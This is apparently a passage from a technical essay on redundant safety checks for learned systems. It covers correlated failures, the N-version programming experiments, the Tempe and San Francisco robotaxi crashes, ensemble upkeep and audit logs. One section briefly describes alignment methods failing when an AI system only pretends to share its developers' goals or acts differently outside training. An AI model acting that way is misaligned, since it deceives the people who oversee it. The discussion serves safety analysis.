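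*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 5%, two independent detectors both miss 0.25% of pedestrians. A correlation of 0.3 between their misses adds 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 1.425 percentage points, for a total of 1.675%. When the first detector misses a pedestrian, the second also misses them about a third of the time, instead of one time in 20.

The gap widens as the detectors get better:

| Each detector misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if ρ = 0.3 | Ratio |
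|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.675% | 6.7 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.307% | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.030% | 301 |

At low miss rates, the *p*² term is negligible and the joint rate is close to 0.3*p*. The second detector catches about 70% of the first one's misses, however good both are. The ratio in the last column is also this pair's value of *c* in the 3*cp*² bound from the previous section. At a fixed correlation, *c* grows as the detectors improve, so the bound loses most of its advantage.

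### Some cases are hard for every version

Two teams that never communicate can still build detectors that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Their argument also works for detectors. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly built detector fails on case *x*. If two teams work separately, both detectors fail on that case with probability θ(*x*)². The average over all cases is:

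average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. If some cases are harder than others, separately built detectors fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose one pedestrian in ten is hard to see, perhaps because of dark clothes at night. Each detector misses 41% of these people and 1% of the others, which averages 5%. Even if the detectors err independently on any given pedestrian, both miss 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01², or 1.69%, of all pedestrians, almost exactly as many as with a correlation of 0.3. Nearly all of these joint misses involve the hard-to-see tenth. A majority vote of three such detectors misses 3.7%, only slightly better than the 5% for a single detector. It would miss 0.725% if the detectors'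 errors were independent across all pedestrians.

The result changes if the detectors tend to miss different cases. Suppose the second detector uses a thermal camera. It detects people in dark clothes well but misses 41% of those standing in front of warm backgrounds, who make up a different tenth of pedestrians. Each detector still misses 5% of pedestrians overall, but both detectors miss only 0.09% of them, less than if their misses were independent. Engineers should therefore look for a second detector that does well on the first one's hard cases, even if its overall miss rate is no better.

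### What learned components have in common

Learned components have several reasons to find the same cases hard:

- Training data. SMIRK's development data contained no construction workers, so a second detector with the same data would have had the same gap.
- Labels. If the people who labelled the images left out pedestrians in wheelchairs, every detector trained on those labels learns to ignore them.
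- Architecture. Two networks that both shrink the image before they process it both lose the detail of small, distant figures.
- Sensors. A dirty lens affects every model that uses that camera. The lane and obstacle outputs in the Synergistic Simplex tests shared their sensors in this way.

The specification can be a shared cause of failure for several guard rails, or for a guard rail and the component it checks. For example, the NOMOS compiler and the people who wrote its reference rules got the same clause of the airline's policy wrong.

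### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

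Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases. A version failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had been through several million tests.

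Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. Based on the published statistics, about 126 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs overlapped far more than that. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a version from the University of California failed on all of them. The California version failed on only 936 of the million cases, so if the two had failed independently, they would have shared less than one failure on average.

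The shared errors were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the ways they can. About half of all faults appeared in two or more versions of the program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misconceptions.

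Voting still greatly reduced failures. On average, a single version failed in about 700 cases per million, and a majority vote of three versions failed in about 40. The published counts imply that the vote would have failed in only about one case per million if the versions had failed independently. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

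### The objections and the answers

The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis and his former student Michael Lyu objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. They cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can still cause failures on the same input, as many did in their own programs, and that the UCLA team never tested for independence. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that it left little room for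 diversity.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, because otherwise the versions disagree and there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a system that must keep working, but Joseph's distinction between a wrong answer and no answer matters where stopping is safe. Swedish railways, for example, used two programs to control signals near Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed.

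The best answer to the critics is a repeat experiment led by NASA, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of another program, using a process close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the group that analysed the results included one of the critics, John Kelly, and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Voting again reduced the average failure rate, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

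All these programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson accept that their result may not extend to other problems. They claim that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, but they never claimed that the method doesn't work.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and test programs on their own, make extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases.

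Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the expected figure. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

Most of the overlap came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle a much smaller circle is enough. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several agents.

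Majority votes of three programs failed 131 times per million cases on average, compared with 387 for single programs. Ron and colleagues conclude that voting among agent-written programs is useful in practice. However, without the worst program, the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Voting helped much less against the shared mistake. 56% of single programs were flawless, and this rose only to 68% for three-program votes.

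### Which kinds of diversity helped

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the effects of different kinds of variety. They asked 12 language models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded the programs that failed basic tests. A program counted as correct if it passed every remaining test for its problem. The success rate was 88% for single programs, 90% for votes among three programs, and 91% for votes among five.

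To separate the effect of shared failures from the quality of the programs, they divided the actual gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have given. For votes of three, the result was 43%. The table compares this measure with the overlap that Ron and colleagues found, measured as the share of pairs of failing programs that failed on exactly the same cases.

| What varied | Identical failures: same | Different | Share of possible gain: same | Different |
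|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | – | – | 27% | 44% |
| Coding agent | 65% | 55% | – | – |
| Programming language | 63% | 55% | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | – | – | 41% | 44% |

Mixing language models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped. But even groups with different models achieved less than half of the possible gain. Some pairs of models had much less overlap in their failures than others, so choosing models that fail on different cases might work better than mixing them at random.

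More diversity did not always mean higher reliability. Votes of five programs from the same model were right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups, probably because the strongest models passed the basic tests more often and so supplied most of the same-model groups. A team with one very good model could therefore lose reliability by adding weaker ones.

Failures overlapped most on difficult inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found that shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance by an average of 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model and means that tests on typical cases can make two versions look more independent than they are.

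C++ programs generated by different models were much less similar in text and structure (a similarity score of 0.55) than those generated by the same model (0.76), but they still failed on the same inputs far more often than chance predicts. Developers therefore can't tell whether programs will fail independently by comparing their code, and comparing the designs of two neural networks is probably no more reliable.

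Both experiments tested programs that language models wrote, not the models' own predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about pairs of detectors. They also did not vary sensors, training data or tasks, so they do not strengthen the physical arguments for combining cameras with radar.

### Shared weaknesses in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, face a similar problem when they combine several training methods. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten methods that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If any one of them is enough to keep the system safe, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

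Dung and Mai compared seven AI alignment methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail, such as a sudden jump in a system's abilities or a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the methods need few resources to use with today's models: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. These three could all fail under the same five conditions, which Dung and Mai attribute mainly to the methods' common training process. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

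Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than measurement, and they call their analysis exploratory. Their recommendation follows from how correlation affects the chance that all the methods fail together. A method that fails in different conditions from the rest can therefore be worth more than a slightly more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

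In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical systems need. They add that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace the missing evidence.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) avoid assuming that two channels fail independently. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Either channel alone can bring the system to a safe state. In a wrapped brake, channel A could be the learned detector, and channel B could be a short rule that brakes for any solid object close ahead.

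The system fails only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, this never happens. If B is imperfect, the worst possibility is that it fails on every case that defeats A, so the system fails as often as A does. This gives the bound:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails in 1 case in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the probability that both fail on the same case is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Two ordinary channels that each fail in 1 case in 1,000, with a correlation of 0.3 between their failures, would both fail in about 3 cases in 10,000, or about 30 times as often as that bound.

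Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two channels, A and B. Multiplying A's failure rate by B's probability of imperfection, the probability that B contains a fault, is valid because a hard case makes A more likely to fail but doesn't change whether B contains a fault.

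The two numbers need different kinds of evidence. About 3,000 independent trials without a failure would support the first. The second is a degree of confidence in a particular design, which Littlewood and Rushby base on extreme simplicity and extensive analysis. For a guard rail, the evidence could include a proof that the code meets its specification, an independent review of the specification, and tests of every possible input, if there are few enough. A track record would also help. By the rule of three, about 300 comparable modules that all turned out to be free of faults would support a figure of 1 in 100, but few organisations have built that many.

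Ordinary care in writing and testing channel B does not make it likely enough to be free of faults. In the 1986 experiment, 21 of the 27 programs failed at least once, although all had passed 200 tests. If channel B were drawn from that group, its probability of imperfection would be at least 78%, and the bound would be little better than channel A's failure rate alone. A usable guard rail has to be much simpler than those programs, which ran to hundreds of lines.

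It also cannot be a learned component. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider a perfect or possibly perfect learned model unlikely for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. The same doubt applies to a written rule that gets its inputs from a learned model, such as an RSS distance calculated from a speed the model estimates.

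A proof about B's code also doesn't cover dangers missing from the specification or faults in parts that both channels share, such as a radar or the brakes. Engineers have to include these in the 1 in 100 figure or calculate them separately.

Doubts about the two numbers can also be linked. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the task. If they have, A fails in 0.55% of cases and B has a 5.5% chance of being imperfect. If they haven't, the figures are 0.05% and 0.5%. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is 3.25 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the simple bound.

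The bound also covers only failures to act, so a guard rail that kept the brakes on permanently would count as perfect by this definition.

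## False interventions, unsafe fallbacks and the cost of upkeep

A guard rail that kept a car's brakes on permanently would make the car unusable. Real guard rails interfere less, but they sometimes override good outputs, act on wrong inputs, or hand control to a fallback that is unsafe in the situation. Extra models and rules also need upkeep, which costs money and creates new ways for the system to fail.

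### Why most interventions can be false

An intervention is false when the guard rail overrides an acceptable output. The share of interventions that are false depends heavily on how rare the hazard is. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on an 11.2-mile loop that the test cars had already driven about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

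Suppose the planner would hit someone once in 50,000 loops, and a guard rail always brakes in time to prevent it. The table shows how many of the guard rail's interventions would be justified.

| False interventions | Number in 50,000 loops | Share of interventions that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 loops | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 loops | 50 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 loops | 5 | 17% |
| 1 in 50,000 loops | 1 | 50% |

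Allowing only one false intervention in 1,000 loops is a strict standard. A loop took about 23 minutes, so a guard rail that checks the path ten times a second makes about 14,000 checks per loop. To meet the standard, it can intervene wrongly in only one check in 14 million, and even then 50 out of every 51 interventions are false.

Improving the planner raises the share of guard rail interventions that are false. If retraining reduces the hazard to one in 500,000 loops, an unchanged guard rail makes 500 false interventions for each justified one.

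A guard rail whose interventions are mostly false can still be worthwhile if each false one does little harm. The baggage gate with 5% precision only blocked some legitimate requests, and SafetyNet's extra passivity only slowed the car down. Hard braking at speed is more dangerous. If one false intervention in 25 led to a rear-end crash, the guard rail in the second row would cause two such crashes for each pedestrian it saved. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, although the NTSB's count does not show how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking.

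### Tempe: a delay to prevent false alarms

Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they delayed their self-driving car's emergency response. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving software and a human operator in the driver's seat. Just before 10 p.m., it hit a woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The software classified each object it detected, then predicted the object's path from its type and past positions. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

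| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
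| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would keep walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

The software then applied a written rule for emergencies, defined as situations in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it started "action suppression", a one-second period without emergency braking. During that second, it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the period began.

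After that second, the rule allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard to make the collision less severe, because Uber had not designed it to.

The fallback was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and the NTSB criticised the change for removing a safety redundancy.

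Several parts failed in different ways. The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but her classification kept changing and the prediction software discarded the evidence of her movement. The emergency rule worked as written, but its specification was faulty. The person serving as the fallback was not watching the road.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the rule's effect. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, to prevent abrupt changes in motion, so reaching 7 m/s² from zero would have taken 1.4 seconds. With that limit, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the one-second delay. The limit therefore mattered as much as the delay.

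Uber could have handled false alarms by having the car brake gently while the software rechecked the hazard. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second slows the car by about 7 mph. Gentle braking makes a false alarm less dangerous than full braking would, and it gives a real pedestrian slightly more time.

The car had a second guard rail, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems. They did not give false alarms as a reason.

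Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the car already had a guard rail with separate sensing, and nobody had worked out how to run it alongside the new software.

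After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when this can only reduce the severity of a collision. It also returned to two operators per car.

### San Francisco: a pull-over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) released a report by its lawyers and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired.

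A human driver in a Nissan hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi started to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped with her underneath, but about 0.05 seconds later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before its final stop. She was severely injured.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly from the point of impact. Here, a frontal impact should have led to an emergency stop. A side impact led to a milder response, in which the car pulled over to the outermost lane before stopping. The software chose to pull over because two of its inputs were wrong:

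- Point of impact. The software inferred this from where it had last tracked the pedestrian. Just before impact, the lidar sensors could see only her raised leg, and the tracking placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact.
- Map. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the milder response would have let it stay. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop.

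Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. It also found that the poor classification of the pedestrian did not affect the response, because the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person. That cautious rule did not help, because the error was in the estimate of her position.

A separate safeguard ended the dragging. The pedestrian's legs made one rear wheel turn differently from the others, and the mismatch in wheel speeds led the software to order a stop 5.8 seconds after impact. This check did not depend on the lidar or the map, so their errors did not affect it. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

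The pull-over was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this state isn't guaranteed to have the lowest possible risk. Pulling over makes sense for a car with a faulty sensor that would otherwise block traffic, but any movement can be disastrous when a person is under the car.

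Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the design. He recommends a short wait for remote staff after a collision. In San Francisco, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

The threshold formula from the section on training supports waiting. Suppose that moving with a person under the car is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should pull over only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. When a car has just hit an object it cannot classify, there is little basis for putting the probability that low.

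A fallback that is rarely used is also hard to test on the road. This was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, so the company had almost no experience of how its software would respond. Cruise also had five grades of response to malfunctions, from finishing the shift to stopping at once in the lane. A wider range of responses makes it easier to fit one to the situation but adds chances to choose the wrong one.

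Koopman is more critical than Exponent of the robotaxi's driving before the crash. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The published version of Exponent's analysis also blacks out much of the detail about the collision rules.

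In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a defect in the collision subsystem could make a car pull over when it should stay where it is. Cruise said it had updated the software to fix the underlying problems.

### The upkeep of several models

Splitting a job among several models takes extra work even when nothing goes wrong. *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, part of a catalogue of design patterns from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends the approach for reliability but lists its drawbacks. Development effort grows in proportion to the number of models, the team needs more skills, and both training and reaching a joint answer may take longer. The catalogue doesn't measure these drawbacks, and their size depends on the system.

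If three detectors each take 50 milliseconds to process an image and run one after another, the answer takes 150 milliseconds. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 3 m in that time, compared with 1 m for a single detector. Running the detectors at the same time avoids this delay but needs about three times the computing power. The combined answer also has to wait for the slowest detector. If each finishes on time in 99.9% of cases and delays are independent, all three do so in only 99.7%. A cascade can reduce the total computation, as Anthropic's two-stage filter did, but hard cases still go through every stage.

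Retraining one model can also disrupt an ensemble even if its other parts stay the same. Suppose a car brakes when the average score of two detectors is above 0.5. One detector typically scores pedestrians at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, for an average of 0.6. If a new version of the first detector scores them at 0.5, the average falls to 0.45 and the car stops braking for them. This can happen even if the new version is better at separating pedestrians from other objects, because the threshold suited the old version's scores.

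Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, gives advice that reduces this problem. His rule for ensembles, which are combinations of models, is to keep them simple:

- A model should either process the original data or combine other models' outputs, but not both.
- A higher score from one of the models should never lower the combined score.
- The models' scores should preferably be calibrated, so that a score of 0.8 means that the answer is right about 80% of the time.

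If every version is calibrated, a score keeps roughly the same meaning after retraining. But the miss rate at a given threshold can change, so engineers have to recheck any cap on errors with new held-out examples. Zinkevich notes that many teams release a new model every quarter or more often. If each model in a combination of five follows that schedule, engineers need to run at least 20 such checks a year.

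Zinkevich also warns about silent failures, where a learned system gets worse without an obvious error. Google's app store once used a data table that was six months out of date, and refreshing it raised the rate of app installations by 2%. Voting can make such failures harder to notice. In the earlier example of three independent detectors with 5% error rates, a majority vote missed 0.725% of pedestrians. If one detector breaks and never reports a pedestrian, the car brakes only when both of the others do. The miss rate rises to 9.75%, almost twice that of a single working detector. False alarms fall from 0.725% to 0.25%, so a team that monitors only false alarms would see an improvement. A team therefore has to monitor each model separately as well as the combined answer.

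### Conflicting rules and growing lists of exceptions

Written rules need no training, but they become harder to maintain as their number grows. A guard rail with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs of rules that could conflict. Three rules can also conflict, as when a lorry breaks down just beyond a railway crossing while a car is on the tracks behind it. No path then satisfies all three rules, which require the car to stop before it hits the lorry, forbid it to stop on the tracks, and forbid it to cross the solid line to pass.

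An engineer could let the car cross the line to clear the tracks. That exception must require the oncoming lane to be empty, and perhaps needs another condition for when the sensors cannot detect far enough ahead. Ten exceptions, each of which may or may not apply, produce up to 1,024 combinations, too many to test well in traffic. Rules that can never conflict, such as RSS's limits on acceleration, avoid this problem. Otherwise, the rules need an order of priority, which the Tempe car's brake module did not have.

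Zinkevich advises switching to machine learning before a set of rules gets complicated. He considers a complex heuristic, or rule of thumb, "unmaintainable", and finds a learned model easier to update. This is a serious argument against large guard rails, but his examples are mostly products such as app rankings and spam filters, where data are plentiful and one mistake does limited harm. Guard rails exist partly for hazards too rare to learn from. Zinkevich also accepts simple rules alongside a model. A spam filter should block a sender who is already on a blacklist without trying to learn what the blacklist means. His advice is therefore compatible with a short guard rail that has a clear purpose, though not with one that has hundreds of exceptions.

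### Waymo's case for fewer models

Waymo, which has tried splitting at scale, makes the strongest case against it. In its August 2026 post, Waymo writes that the industry used to rely on many specialised modules, including one to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to recognise when a traffic light changed. Waymo says this "modular spaghetti" became unmaintainable at scale.

Waymo now prefers a few large models, each trained on much more data. These can learn what matters in a scene without relying on assumptions that engineers built into separate modules. It also argues that large models keep improving with more data and computing power, as language models have.

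The San Francisco crash illustrates another possible advantage of larger models. Cruise's software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked each path only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. A model trained on whole traffic scenes might learn that a collision in the next lane is also dangerous for the robotaxi, although neither Exponent nor Waymo tested this.

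Waymo's argument does not apply equally to every way of dividing work among models. Its old modules did different jobs, while single-metric models do the same job with different priorities. The upkeep problem is similar, because each model needs its own data, tests and updates. Waymo gives no figures for the old design's cost or error rates, so its account is informed testimony rather than a measured comparison. The account also does not show that a single model can replace two detectors with different sensors. Waymo calls the combination of cameras, lidar and radar indispensable, though it combines them as inputs to its models.

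Waymo also keeps parts of its system separate when one has to check another or when they must work at different speeds. It calls its separate validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars. It uses a separate AI critic to find bad driving in simulations and road data, because the driving system would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, helps with unusual scenes such as a police officer directing traffic, but it is too slow to control the car, so faster software does that.

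This suggests that the case against using many models applies more strongly to splitting a model than to wrapping one. Every single-metric model adds training and threshold work, and its benefit depends on failing in different cases from the others. A validation layer, like the guard rail in Simplex, can stay the same when the planner changes if the planner still outputs paths in the same form. Any learned parts of Waymo's layer will still need their own retraining and testing. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes also show that a wrapper needs as much care as the component it protects. For a team that can maintain only one extra part, a small check with its own source of information is probably a better choice than a second detector with the same sensors and training data.

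## What an auditor can check

An auditor has to judge a system that other people built. Regulators, insurers and a developer's own safety staff all do this work, and they may want four different things:

- to read the rule behind a decision
- to prove that the code enforces the rule
- to replay a decision from its log and get the same result
- to estimate how often the whole system fails

| | Guard rail | Ensemble of learned models |
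|---|---|---|
| Read the rule | Yes | Only the rule that combines the answers |
| Prove that the code enforces it | Yes, if the rule is precise enough | Only for the combination rule |
| Replay a decision | Yes, from the logged facts and the rule's version | Yes, from the full inputs and the exact model versions |
| Estimate the failure rate | No | No |

An auditor can't get the failure rate from either design, because a proof about a rule doesn't show how often the rule's inputs are wrong. The log doesn't provide it either, because a dangerous action that a guard rail fails to recognise appears there as an ordinary permitted one.

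The auditor needs a random sample of permitted actions. Suppose a booking agent makes 50,000 permitted calls a month. If the auditor checks 300 of them against the policy and finds no violations, the rule of three puts the violation rate below 1% with about 95% confidence, so up to 500 calls a month could still violate the policy. Sampling is harder for a car, because the list of objects it detected doesn't include a pedestrian it missed.

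### One blocked cancellation, field by field

The log record below is an invented example. It describes the forbidden cancellation from the section on language-model agents, in which a customer claims to have bought an economy ticket that morning.

| Field | Value | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:03 UTC | Gives the clock reading that the rule used |
| Conversation and step | 4817, step 6 | Leads to the customer's messages and the agent's earlier calls |
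| Agent version | Model build 31 | Shows which learned component proposed the call |
| Proposed call | `cancel_reservation`, reservation K7Q2ZD | Shows what would have happened without the gate |
| Facts read | Booked 2 October, 13:40 UTC; economy; no insurance; flight scheduled | Supplies the inputs for a replay |
| Source of facts | Reservation database, revision 12 of the record | Lets the auditor check the facts themselves |
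| Rule | Cancellation rule, version 3 | Identifies the code to run |
| Policy text | The sentence that lists the four grounds for cancelling | Lets the auditor compare the rule with the policy |
| Conditions | Within 24 hours: no. Cancelled by airline: no. Business class: no. Insured reason: no | Shows why the rule rejected the call |
| Decision | Reject | Gives the result that a replay should reproduce |
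| Message to agent | "Cancellation not allowed: booked 72 hours ago…" | Shows what the agent had to work with |
| Next step | Agent offers a different flight | Shows whether the agent recovered |

To replay the decision, the auditor runs version 3 of the rule on the logged facts and time. The booking was 72 hours and 23 minutes old and none of the other grounds applied, so the rule should reject the call again.

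A replay must use the logged time. Suppose the gate allowed a cancellation 20 hours after booking, and the auditor replays the call a week later. If the rule uses the current time, it will reject the call, and a correct decision will look like an error. The log also needs a separate result for a crashed gate. Otherwise, if the system fails open, the auditor would mistake an unchecked call for an approved one.

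An auditor can't tell from the record whether the database had the right booking time or whether the airline's policy is fair. The auditor also can't tell why the agent proposed a forbidden call, because the language model made that decision.

### Where readable rules stop helping

A readable rule may depend on learned perception. Suppose a car may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) uses a similar example. The car might find its position by GPS, but it needs computer vision to measure the light and check for fog. If the fog detector misses one foggy stretch in 20, the car will drive itself through that stretch, and its log will still show full compliance with the rule.

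A proof has a different limit, because it doesn't check whether the specification is correct. The compiled telecom rule that got its policy clause backwards could still have been proved to meet its specification.

Proofs about learned models cover much less. According to the National Academies, researchers test their verification methods on small image collections, and the methods are orders of magnitude behind current perception models. The proofs typically show that slight changes to an image's pixels don't change the model's answer. Snow and fog change an image in ways that are much harder to define mathematically.

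Many readable rules can also be hard to understand together. Suppose an agent may give refunds of up to €300, vouchers of up to €200 and goodwill payments of up to €100. An auditor may want to know the most that one customer can receive. That is €600 if each limit applies once per customer, but there is no maximum if the limits apply to each call, because the agent can repeat the payments.

If the rules depend on few facts, an auditor can use a program to test every combination of those facts and list each one in which the rules allow an unacceptable result. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, which a computer can test in seconds. Someone still has to define "unacceptable", so this check also depends on a specification.

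### Which model objected, but not why

Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, one tuned to avoid misses and the other to avoid false alarms. The log shows that the first gave an object a score of 0.31, above its threshold of 0.10, and the second gave it 0.42, below its threshold of 0.90. The car therefore braked gently.

An auditor can see that the low-false-alarm detector's output counted against hard braking. The auditor also knows that this detector reports only very clear cases, so a negative result is weak evidence that the road was empty. Single-metric models are more informative in this respect than several general-purpose models would be.

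But an auditor can't tell from the log why the score was 0.42. The object may have been a lamppost, a person in a dark coat, or a kind of pedestrian missing from the training data. No written rule connects the image to the score. The National Academies point out that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples.

Some tools highlight the parts of an image that most affected a score, or find the training examples that influenced it. The National Academies compare these tools to debuggers, which help programmers find faults but take a lot of work to use. An auditor might use them to investigate one serious crash, but not every disagreement in a month of driving.

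Replay is also harder for an ensemble, because the auditor needs the original images and the exact version of every model. Small rounding differences between processors can change the answer when a score is very close to its threshold.

### A safety case built on a monitor

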